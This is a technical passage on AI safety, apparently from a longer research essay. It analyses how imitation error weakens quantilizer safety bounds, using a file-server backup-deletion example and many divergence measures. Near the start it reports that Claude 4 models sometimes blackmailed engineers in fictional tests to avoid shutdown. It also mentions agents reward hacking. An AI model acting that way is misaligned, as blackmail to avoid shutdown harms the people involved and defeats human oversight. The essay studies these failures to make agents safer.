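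Tuning often makes a model safer, so a developer may prefer a tuned base, but the effects of pretraining can persist. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same tuning and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. However, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better after tuning than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so pretraining data alone is a poor predictor of how a tuned model will behave.

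Tuning can also fail to cover some situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and didn't carry over well to tool use. They hypothesise that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one set of experiments, training on documents about the model's intended character and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

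Developers have deliberately moved a tuned model away from what people would write, so the case for using it as the base distribution has to rest on tests of the tuned model.

### When a machine takes the same action

Even an imitator with M exactly equal to H may not match the human safety record if it makes many more decisions. Twenty administrators who each make ten relevant decisions a day make 50,000 in a working year. If one decision in a million deletes a backup, they lose a backup once every 20 years. An agent that serves many companies might make 100,000 decisions a day, and at the same rate it would lose a backup every ten days. With selection at q = 0.01, it could lose ten a day.

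The cost of an action also depends on what happens next. For example, colleagues may notice a deletion and restore the files before anyone needs them. Let c<sub>P</sub>(a) be the average cost when a person takes action a, and c<sub>G</sub>(a) the average cost when the agent does. The human record is evidence about E<sub>H</sub>[c<sub>P</sub>], but the bound depends on E<sub>H</sub>[c<sub>G</sub>]. If colleagues prevent all harm from 99 in 100 of the administrators' deletions and nobody watches the agent, the agent's average cost per deletion is 100 times as high. At q = 0.01, its expected cost could then be 10,000 times the administrators'.

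Some checks block an action before it takes effect, which can distort the training data. A log of typed commands may include deletions that the server refused because the administrator lacked permission. The company records these as harmless, but the imitator learns to issue them, and an agent with wider permissions will carry them out.

Copies of one agent may also fail together. A misleading disk label might confuse one administrator in twenty, while twenty copies of the agent could all misread it on the same night. Losing every copy of a file at once is much worse than losing the same number over several years, when there is time to replace each one.

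A company can apply some of the same checks to the agent, for example by requiring a colleague's approval for deletions or keeping deleted files for a month. It could also limit the agent to 200 decisions a day, but that is no more than the twenty administrators already make together.

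## Which measures of imitation error preserve the bound

To apply the human safety record to the imitator, a designer needs a limit on how far M can be from H. An imitator that is nearly perfect by one measure of that distance can be a hundred times too dangerous by another. Suppose that H describes the right people and that an action does the same harm whoever takes it, so that imitation error is the only remaining problem.

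### The corrected bound

The imitator's expected cost differs from people's by the error term, Σ (M(a) − H(a))c(a). Its negative parts come from harmful actions that the imitator takes less often than people do. Leaving them out can only raise the total, and it spares the designer from having to argue that one error makes up for another. What remains is the imitator's *excess cost*,

X = Σ max(M(a) − H(a), 0) c(a).

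The quantilizer multiplies the imitator's expected cost by at most 1/q, so

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ (E<sub>H</sub>[c] + X)/q.

In the example with one harmful action, deleting the only backup, H(A) = 10<sup>-6</sup>, M(A) = 10<sup>-4</sup>, c(A) = 1 and q = 0.01. The bound on expected cost calculated from the human record alone is 10<sup>-4</sup>. The excess cost is 10<sup>-4</sup> − 10<sup>-6</sup> = 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Including it raises the bound to the valid value of (10<sup>-6</sup> + 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>)/0.01 = 10<sup>-2</sup>, which equals the quantilizer's expected cost.

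A designer can't calculate X directly, because that would require a full list of costs and human probabilities. Each of the following measures bounds X using less information.

### Total variation

The *total variation distance* is the total probability that the imitator has put in the wrong place:

TV(M, H) = Σ max(M(a) − H(a), 0) = ½ Σ |M(a) − H(a)|.

If no action costs more than C, then X is at most C × TV(M, H), and

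E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ (E<sub>H</sub>[c] + C × TV(M, H))/q.

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists the step from H to M among many *change of measure inequalities*, which bound an average under one distribution using an average under another.

When the backup is the imitator's only error, the distance is 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and the formula gives the correct 10<sup>-2</sup>. But suppose the imitator also clears temporary files 25% of the time, where administrators do so 20% of the time, and empties the recycle bin less often to make up the difference. This harmless error raises the distance to about 0.05 and the bound to 5, which is uninformative because no agent's cost can exceed 1. Total variation counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not the action is harmful, and an imitator makes many more errors about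 harmless actions than about disasters. To guarantee at most twice the promised 10<sup>-4</sup>, the distance over all actions would have to be at most 10<sup>-6</sup>.

The measure works even less well for robots. An imitator whose movements are all very close to the expert's may never repeat one exactly, and the measure is then 1, its maximum. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) relates imitation error to the largest gap in expected cost between imitator and expert, over all the cost functions the designer considers possible. If cost can change by at most L per millimetre, the gap is at most L times the average distance between their movements. Costs on a file server aren't smooth in this way, because changing one character in a command can delete a different folder.

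Total variation is also a poor limit to place on the agent itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that an agent under such a limit makes an action more likely only if it scores that action highest. With a limit of 0.01 and the administrators themselves as the base, the agent would shift 1% of its probability onto deleting the backup, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the same base would delete it in 0.01% of decisions.

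### A limit on every ratio

Suppose instead that M(a) ≤ K × H(a) for every action. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up gives E<sub>M</sub>[c] ≤ K × E<sub>H</sub>[c], so

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ K × E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q.

This repair keeps the form of the original guarantee. It requires no upper limit on cost, and halving the humans' expected cost still halves the bound. With K = 2, the quantilizer would delete the backup with probability at most 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per decision. The imitator in the example has K = 100, which again gives a bound of 10<sup>-2</sup>.

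No weaker condition gives a multiplicative guarantee for every possible cost, because all the cost could fall on the action with the largest ratio. A designer who knows some actions are harmless can ignore their ratios. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator designed to achieve K = 1, meaning that it never gives an action more probability than the person does.

A ratio limit with a few exceptions is more realistic than one with none. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, use the *hockey-stick divergence*, which adds up only the probability above K times the human level:

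E<sub>K</sub>(M‖H) = Σ max(M(a) − K × H(a), 0).

They prove that the imitator's probability for any set of actions is at most K times the human probability plus this divergence. The same argument works for costs up to C:

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ (K × E<sub>H</sub>[c] + C × E<sub>K</sub>(M‖H))/q.

At K = 1 this is the total variation bound. At K = 1.25 the extra clearing of temporary files no longer adds to the divergence, because 25% is 1.25 times 20%. The remaining divergence, about 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, comes entirely from the backup, and the bound falls from 5 to the correct 10<sup>-2</sup>.

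### Rényi divergence and where quantilizers come from

*Rényi divergence* is a family of measures that includes both KL divergence and the largest ratio. For an order α above zero and different from 1,

D<sub>α</sub>(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(a)<sup>α</sup>Q(a)<sup>1−α</sup>.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that it becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/Q(a) as α grows without limit. They also show that it never decreases as the order rises, so a limit at a high order also holds at every lower one.

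An agent might choose a distribution P to maximise its average score minus a penalty, γ × D<sub>α</sub>(P‖B), for moving away from the base B. At order 1, the best choice is the KL-regularised policy that developers use to tune language models. At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio of P to B, and a quantilizer has the highest average score for any given largest ratio. Taylor noticed that the best choice is therefore a quantilizer, with q determined by γ.

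On the ten-action file server, γ = 100 gives a q of about 0.15. The optimum stays there down to γ = 45, but at γ = 44 it jumps to q = 0.000001, and the agent always deletes the backup. A ratio of a million adds only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the divergence, and at γ = 44 the 900 GB outweigh the resulting penalty. Fixing q directly avoids such jumps.

The same measure can compare the imitator with people. If K is the largest ratio M(a)/H(a), the infinite-order divergence from H to M is ln K. Ratios multiply along the chain from people to imitator to quantilizer, so their logarithms add:

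D<sub>∞</sub>(S‖H) ≤ ln(1/q) + ln K.

In the running example, both terms are ln 100, or 4.6. They add up to 9.2, which is ln 10,000, and the quantilizer deletes the backup 10,000 times as often as the administrators do.

Below the infinite order, the steps no longer add up so neatly. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) uses these divergences to limit how much one person's data can affect a published result, and proves several weaker rules for combining them. One of these, applied to a quantilizer, is

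D<sub>α</sub>(S‖H) ≤ (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/q) + D<sub>α</sub>(M‖H) for α > 1.

The multiplier on ln(1/q) is 2 at order α = 2 and about 1.1 at α = 10. It grows without limit as α approaches 1, so the rule gives no useful result for KL divergence, which is the α = 1 case.

Bounds of finite order also constrain rare events less tightly than common ones. *Renyi Differential Privacy* gives an example equivalent to a divergence of 0.1 at order 10. The probability of an event can then rise from 0.5 to 0.586, an increase of 17%. A one-in-a-thousand event can become roughly twice as likely, and a one-in-a-million event 4.36 times as likely. The paper notes that a user must estimate the original risk before deciding whether the increase is tolerable. The designer of a quantilizer therefore needs to know H(a) for actions that people almost never take.

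### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides it by the human probability:

χ²(M‖H) = Σ (M(a) − H(a))²/H(a).

The χ² divergence is equivalent to the Rényi divergence of order 2, since D<sub>2</sub> = ln(1 + χ²). It divides each squared difference in probability by H(a), so an excess on a rare action adds far more than the same excess on a common one. In the running example, shifting 99 millionths of probability onto the backup gives a χ² divergence of 0.0098. Shifting the same amount between two actions that each have a 10% probability under H would give about 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup>.

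To get from this to a cost, one needs the *mean squared cost* under H, which is the average of c(a)². One of the inequalities that Ohnishi and Honorio collect leads to

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ (E<sub>H</sub>[c] + √(χ²(M‖H) × E<sub>H</sub>[c²]))/q.

Here the mean squared cost is 10<sup>-6</sup>, so the square root is 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and the bound is again 10<sup>-2</sup>. Their table also contains a shorter version, E<sub>M</sub>[c] ≤ √((χ² + 1) × E<sub>H</sub>[c²]), but in this example it would give a bound of about 0.1 even for a perfect imitator.

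The bound does not require a maximum cost, but calculating it requires knowing how human harm divides into common small losses and rare large ones. Suppose the administrators' only harmful action has a probability of one in a billion and a cost of 1,000. Their average cost is still 10<sup>-6</sup>, but the mean squared cost is now 10<sup>-3</sup>, and the same divergence gives a bound of about 0.31. A company's records provide the least information about these rare, large losses.

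Some experiments support preferring chi-squared to KL divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) used both to keep trained agents near a base policy in five environments, including glucose control, and found that chi-squared often did better at preventing reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. As the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the base policy's grows, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty exponentially. Limiting how often the agent reached each combination of situation and action also helped, compared with limiting only its choices within each situation. These experiments didn't test the distance between the base policy and the people it imitates, only the distance between the agent and the base policy.

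That second distance is harder to estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates chi-squared either by training a *discriminator*, a model that learns to distinguish two policies by their behaviour, or by counting how often each combination occurs in samples. Neither method would work well for the backup. If H(A) is one in a million, ten thousand recorded decisions by administrators have only a 1% chance of including a deletion, so the records could hardly show whether H(A) is that high or only one in a billion.

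### KL divergence from people to the imitator

KL divergence is the usual measure in machine learning, and its two directions give very different protection. The direction that averages over the imitator's actions is

KL(M‖H) = Σ M(a) ln(M(a)/H(a)).

Liu and colleagues derive their limits by a simple reduction. Merge all the actions into two outcomes, "A happens" and "A doesn't happen". Merging outcomes can never increase the divergence between two distributions, so the divergence between two weighted coins is at most the divergence between M and H. With m = M(A) and h = H(A), this gives

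m ln(m/h) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL(M‖H).

They prove that no other method can get a better limit on m from h and the divergence alone.

Suppose that KL(M‖H) is one *nat*, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms, and that people take A once in a million decisions. The imitator could take A in up to 9.5% of decisions. If people took it once in a trillion decisions, the limit would still be 4.3%. Making A a million times rarer among people only roughly halves the limit on the imitator, because h appears only inside a logarithm. At q = 0.01, neither limit rules out a quantilizer that takes A every time.

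If KL(M‖H) is finite, the imitator never takes actions that people never take, because the divergence is infinite whenever H(A) is zero and M(A) isn't. But ordinary training doesn't keep KL(M‖H) finite.

### What log loss guarantees

Training on log loss reduces the opposite direction,

KL(H‖M) = Σ H(a) ln(H(a)/M(a)),

which averages over what people do. An action that people never take adds nothing to this sum, however much probability the imitator gives it. It can affect the divergence only by leaving less probability for everything else. Reducing the actions to two outcomes again, with h = 0, gives

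M(A) ≤ 1 − e<sup>−KL(H‖M)</sup>.

When the divergence is small, the limit on M(A) is almost equal to it. An imitator within one nat of the human distribution could take a humanly impossible action 63% of the time, and one within 0.01 nats could take it 1% of the time. Certifying a limit of one in a million requires a divergence of at most about 10<sup>-6</sup> nats.

That figure applies to the whole action, and a written plan may have 1,000 tokens. The divergence of the plan is the sum of the average divergences of its tokens, so the designer can allow only about 10<sup>-9</sup> nats per token. At 0.001 nats per token, which is still very good, the total is one nat and the limit is back at 63%. Such an imitator may still be safe, since its errors may all be in punctuation, but the log loss doesn't show whether the errors are harmless or include harmful actions such as deleting a backup.

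In the running example, the imitator's error makes the quantilizer's valid bound a hundred times worse than the promised one, but its average log loss is only about 9.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> nats higher than a perfect imitator's. That is less than 10<sup>-7</sup> nats per token in a plan of 1,000 tokens. The imitator gives every harmless action slightly too little probability, which adds 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> nats to the average. Its loss is lower on the rare occasions when an administrator deletes the backup, which subtracts 10<sup>-6</sup> × ln 100, or about 0.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> nats.

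If M(A) were 0.01 instead, the increase would be about 0.01 nats. The bound would be 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. The quantilizer would delete the backup every time, because that action would fill the whole top 1% of its base distribution.

Standard guarantees for behavioural cloning are weaker still, because they first convert KL divergence into total variation. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this with Pinsker's inequality. For a single decision with costs up to C, its guarantee becomes

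E<sub>M</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>H</sub>[c] + C√(KL(H‖M)/2).

In the running example, a divergence of 9.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> nats gives an excess of up to 0.0069 and a bound of about 0.69 after selection, compared with a true cost of 0.01. Certifying an excess of one in a million this way would require a divergence of 2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> nats. If each step in a sequence of decisions has 99% of the weight of the one before, the excess is 10,000 times as large.

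*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives an upper limit on imitation error for a given amount of data, assuming the learner is trained with log loss and chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's own. The squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√M(a) − √H(a))², is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of policies, n the number of demonstrations and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If people never take A, M(A) is no larger than this distance. With a million policies and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing that M(A) is at most one in a million then takes about 37 million demonstrations of the whole task. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so its guarantee would be much weaker, although networks often learn better than such counts suggest.

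### The measures compared

The table applies each measure to the running example and gives the largest value that would guarantee M(A) ≤ 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. This limit is twice the administrators' rate, so it would keep the quantilizer's cost within twice the original bound.

| Measure | Value in the example | Largest value for M(A) ≤ 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | Limit on M(A) if people never take A |
|---|---|---|---|
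| Total variation | 9.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | The distance itself |
| Largest ratio, K | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| χ²(M‖H) | 0.0098 | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0 |
| KL(M‖H) | 3.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0 |
| KL(H‖M) | 9.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1 − e<sup>−KL(H‖M)</sup> |

If administrators deleted the backup once in a billion decisions instead of once in a million, the threshold for doubling that rate would be a thousand times stricter under every measure except the ratio, where it would still be 2.

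A designer who could reliably sort actions into harmful and harmless could relax these demands by comparing only the total probability that M and H assign to harmful actions, ignoring differences among harmless ones. But quantilization is meant for designers who can't list the harmful actions in advance.

### Two short distances and an infinite one

Even if an agent S is close to an imitator M in KL divergence, and M is close to the humans H it imitates, S may be far from H. Proposition 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* states that KL(S‖M) and KL(H‖M) can both be smaller than any chosen positive number while KL(S‖H) is infinite.

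The proof needs only one action, A, that people (H) never take. If the imitator (M) takes A with probability 10<sup>-4</sup> and the agent (S) copies the imitator exactly, then KL(S‖M) is zero and KL(H‖M) is about 10<sup>-4</sup> nats. But even before the agent has optimised anything, KL(S‖H) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes A. A developer could therefore train an imitator to a very low log loss, keep the agent very close to it, and still have no limit on the agent's divergence from people.

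Carey states the consequence for hidden loss in part (b) of Theorem 6, and the result extends to any agent that gives some probability to an action outside the human demonstrations. Let the hidden loss be m for that action and zero for all others. The humans never take the action, so their average hidden loss is zero for every m and satisfies any requirement the designer might set. The agent's expected hidden loss is m times its probability of taking the action, so it grows without limit as m increases.

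Even a tiny imitation error can break the bound if the cost has no ceiling. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a trillion to a command that no administrator would ever issue. After selection at q = 0.01, the quantilizer could issue it with probability as high as 10<sup>-10</sup>. If the command's cost is at most a million, it adds at most 10<sup>-4</sup> to the expected cost. Without a ceiling, its contribution could be arbitrarily large, and further training wouldn't change this unless it reduced the imitator's probability to exactly zero.

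## Why trained imitators give probability to actions humans never take

Ordinary training never reduces an action's probability to exactly zero, since log loss would be infinite if a person took that action. A language model gives every token some probability because its final step, the *softmax*, computes each probability from an exponential, which is always positive. Every command that can be written in tokens therefore has some probability, including commands that no administrator would ever issue.

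### The floor under every action

The simplest imitator just counts. If administrators emptied the recycle bin in 750 of 5,000 recorded decisions, it gives that action a probability of 15%. An action missing from the records would get zero. *Add-one smoothing* prevents this by pretending that the records contain one extra example of every action. For N demonstrations, A available actions and N(a) examples of action a,

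M(a) = (N(a) + 1)/(N + A).

A is a number in this formula, so M(backup) denotes the imitator's probability of deleting the only backup. An action that nobody took gets probability 1/(N + A), the minimum for any action, however harmful.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives the formula from log loss. Its training method adds a penalty of −ln M(a) for every available action, which has the same effect as one extra example of each action. The paper's proof also needs a minimum probability, because KL(H‖M) is otherwise unbounded. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without such a minimum, training on log loss can do arbitrarily badly when no available model matches the expert exactly.

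Suppose the file server has 5,000 possible actions and the company has 5,000 records, none of which shows anyone deleting the only backup. Then M(backup) = 1/10,000, the figure from the running example and 100 times the administrators' true rate. Lowering M(backup) to the true rate of one in a million would take 995,000 records. If the 5,000 records contain 400 different actions, the other 4,600 actions together get 46% of the probability, which lowers the recycle bin's share from 15% to about 7.5%.

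A guarantee that covers every possible expert requires far more data. For a single decision with 5,000 actions, the paper's bound needs about 80 trillion demonstrations to ensure, with 99% confidence, that KL(H‖M) is at most 10<sup>-6</sup> nats.

### What the records leave out

Add-one smoothing reserves too much probability for unseen actions in this example. The *Good–Turing* estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is better. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new as roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

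The reason is that a record's action would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 4,999 records exactly when that action occurs once in the whole collection. If 150 actions occur once, this is true of 150 of the 5,000 records, so about 3% of the administrators' next decisions should be actions that the records don't contain.

Spreading 3% evenly over the 4,600 unseen actions gives each a probability of about 6.5 in a million. This is much better than 100 in a million, but still more than six times the rate at which administrators delete the backup.

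The 3% is correct, because people really do take new actions that often. The records are enough to estimate that total, but not to tell which unseen actions people will take. If people's new decisions all fall on 1,000 of the 4,600 unseen actions, spreading the 3% evenly puts about 2.3% on actions that nobody takes. This is *excess tail probability*, the probability that M gives to rare or never-seen actions beyond what H gives them.

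A neural network gives more of the reserve to actions that resemble those in the records. This usually helps, since a familiar command with a new folder name is a likely next decision. But deleting the only backup looks very much like deleting an old one, which administrators do all the time. If the network gave deleting the only backup 1/300 of the reserve, M(backup) would be 10<sup>-4</sup> again.

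Studying the same 5,000 records more carefully can't show whether the true deletion rate is zero or one in a million, because the records would almost certainly contain no deletions in either case. When the evidence leaves several rates possible, the average of those rates, weighted by their probabilities, has the lowest expected log loss. If the records left even odds between "never" and "once in 5,000 decisions", the best prediction would be one in 10,000. An imitator can therefore make the predictions its training rewards and still give non-negligible probability to an action people never take.

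How quickly more data helps depends on how common rare items are. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, calculate the rate for a power law, where the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i<sup>α</sup>. After m samples, the share of items seen exactly once shrinks in proportion to m<sup>1/α − 1</sup>. They measured an α of 1.5 for solutions to programming contests, so cutting the share tenfold would take 1,000 times as much data. For short stories, α was about 1.1, and the same cut would take around ten billion times as much. These figures come from counting single tokens, and whole plans could follow a different law.

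### Errors from error-free text

An imitator trained on records with no errors can still make errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves. A model that produced only valid text could also be used to recognise valid text, so where valid text is hard to recognise, the model must produce some invalid text.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. We can turn the model into a classifier by calling a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let f be the share of errors that the classifier accepts, and g the share of valid text that it rejects, with each valid text weighted by its frequency in the training distribution. On a test made up half of valid text and half of random errors, the classifier's error rate is (f + g)/2.

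Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together the accepted errors have a probability of at least f. Now consider the texts below the threshold. They make up a share g of the training distribution, and a calibrated model gives them about the same total. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are only |V| of them and each is below 1/|E|. Errors must make up the rest. Adding the two amounts gives

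error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − (calibration gap).

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Training on log loss tends to close this gap, because if a gap remained, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would lower the loss.

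Birthdays illustrate the theorem because they can't be inferred from a person's name. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts some terms that lower this to about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million, before accounting for any calibration gap. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked this error rate to the Good–Turing estimate.

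Many facts about a file server are as arbitrary as a birthday, such as which drive holds the only copy of the accounts. The administrators know which drive it is, so they never erase it, and the records of their actions contain no such error. An imitator whose training data includes the drive's name once or not at all may erase the drive while carrying out an otherwise sensible plan.

The theorem doesn't imply that every imitator makes every kind of error. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate knowledgeable people poorly. Kalai and colleagues limit the result to calibrated models, and later tuning often reduces calibration, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2023 paper also finds no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. For example, an imitator may well learn never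 to delete the last copy but still be wrong about which copy is the last.

### Small errors in long actions

When an action is a written plan or a long series of commands, the imitator has many chances to depart from what a person would do. If each step has a probability ε of being one that no person would take there, and these chances are independent, a plan of T steps contains at least one such step with probability

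1 − (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>.

| Chance per step, ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

Most of these steps will be harmless, such as an odd choice of word, but the model predicts each new step from everything it has already written, so an odd step can lead to more. If the model never recovers, a slip spoils the rest of the plan, which is half of it on average, and the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. For 1,000 steps and ε = 1 in 100,000, this comes to 5 bad steps per plan, compared with 0.01 if the model recovers at once.

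This quadratic growth was long the standard objection to behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that training on log loss can avoid it. The log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole plan, so the training directly fits the distribution of complete plans. For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on the imitator's extra cost doesn't depend on T. The proof assumes that one network handles every step, that this network could represent the expert exactly, and that the total cost of a run has a fixed ceiling. The table is consistent with this result because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, which lowers ε. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with longer runs.

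The bound is weaker when the expert's behaviour varies. Making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many demonstrations if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but can take 100 times as many for experts who vary, as administrators do.

The assumption that the network could represent the expert also matters a good deal. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "was completely out of", its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so over the two sentences it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the network can't represent the expert, the error can again grow with length. Even if some available model is within a squared Hellinger distance of 10<sup>-6</sup> of the expert, next-token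 training may produce one whose squared distance is about 10<sup>-3</sup> for a plan of 1,000 tokens. In the worst case, every training method that sums a loss over the steps has this problem. Other methods avoid it in principle, but the paper gives evidence that they would be too slow to run.

Slips in the demonstrations cause a further difficulty if the designer wants to imitate the administrators at their most careful. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step noise replaces the expert's intended action with probability η. To match the expert without the noise, a method that learns only from recorded runs needs a number of demonstrations that grows like (1/(1 − η))<sup>T</sup>, where T is the number of steps. With η = 1% and 1,000 steps, this factor is more than 20,000. The growth becomes polynomial if the learner can ask the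 same imperfect expert what to do in situations the learner reaches.

Imitation is harder for robots in another way, because their movements vary continuously. Many robot imitators are trained to minimise the squared distance to the expert's movement, which teaches them to average the movements they have seen. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is to drive straight into it. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, lists such invalid in-between actions among the main weaknesses of simple cloning.

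*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that an imitator can fail badly even when the expert is deterministic. The paper constructs tasks in which disturbances die out on their own and the expert's cost is always zero. If an imitator responds smoothly to the current state and is equally random in every state, its worst-case cost after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05<sup>T</sup> times the smallest achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05<sup>T</sup> is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

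The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's corrections keep each system steady, but the corrections for one destabilise the other. In the paper's simulation, even sending the system no commands eventually did better than the learned imitators. This case is especially bad for a quantilizer, because the human bound is E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q = 0 while the imitator does harm.

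This construction fails if the imitator uses *action chunking*, committing to several movements at a time, or a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct responses to the same state. Demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states also help. But for systems that are unstable to begin with, the paper proves that no method relying on demonstrations alone can always avoid exponential growth.

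Later work explains some of these remedies. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that predicting actions from past states reduces error accumulation as much as chunking does, even though the imitator still decides at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that sorting movements into bins and training on log loss keeps error growth polynomial, as long as the system is stable and the probabilities of the binned movements change gradually with the state.

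### Distortions in language and driving models

Measuring excess tail probability directly requires knowing the true distribution, and nobody knows it for human language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, instead created an artificial language. They trained a version of the early language model GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the true language, since they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones.

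When tested on 500,000 new real sentences, the models gave them too little probability, and the shortfall was greatest for the rarest. To find out where the missing probability had gone, the researchers made 15 million damaged sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After enough of these edits, the model gave the sentences too much probability. This model had trained on 30 million sentences, by which point its error on real sentences had almost stopped shrinking.

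The models are old and small by current standards, and the artificial language is simpler than English. But the GPT-2 imitators had an important advantage because they shared the basic design of the model that defined the language. The total probability such an imitator gives to rare sentences could look about right even though much of it goes to sentences the language hardly ever produces.

Cao and colleagues looked for drift in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a human text and let it continue. If a model matched people exactly, the average unpredictability of its own tokens would equal its log loss on the human continuation. Instead, the models' output became less predictable as it grew longer, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

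Making the models larger helped little with prose. On Wikipedia articles and short stories, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times the size has about 11% less of this error, although newer model families improved somewhat faster. For code, the same increase in size would cut the error by about half. Developers usually limit the drift by suppressing unlikely tokens, and instruction tuning has a similar effect. The study measured unpredictability rather than harm, so it shows that long outputs leave the human distribution but not how often they become dangerous.

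Cheng, Murray and Burdick tested models of human drivers on rare events more directly in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, using recordings of cars on German motorways. For each test car, they found earlier cars in almost identical situations and fitted a model to what those drivers did next. They also gave the model the lane the driver was heading for. Then they counted how often real cars left the region where the model predicted they would stay.

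A bell-curve model was roughly right about events with a probability of at least 1% but highly inaccurate about rarer ones. Combining up to four bell curves didn't help. A method that estimated the region directly from the data did better for common events, but it also became less reliable for rarer ones. Errors of several orders of magnitude were common in the tails. These were simple statistical models, though Cheng and colleagues note that most neural networks for predicting traffic also output bell curves.

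They estimate that human drivers have a safety violation in fewer than one in ten million ten-second periods. Extrapolating from their results suggests that a model would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving to be accurate at one in a hundred million. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A designer using such a model as the base for a driving quantilizer would need it to be accurate about these rare events, for which there is too little data.

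### When the imitator gives too little probability

Giving too little probability to rare but real behaviour, the tendency LeBrun and colleagues found, can make an imitator safer or more dangerous. An imitator that never learned a rare harmful human behaviour has a lower expected cost than the people it imitates, so it is a better base distribution.

People's rare precautions are harder for an imitator to learn. Suppose that in one decision in 1,000, the copy an administrator is about to delete is the only backup. Administrators notice and stop in 999 out of 1,000 such cases, so they delete the only backup in one decision in a million. The company's 5,000 records contain only about five of these cases, so the imitator has little chance to learn what the administrators noticed.

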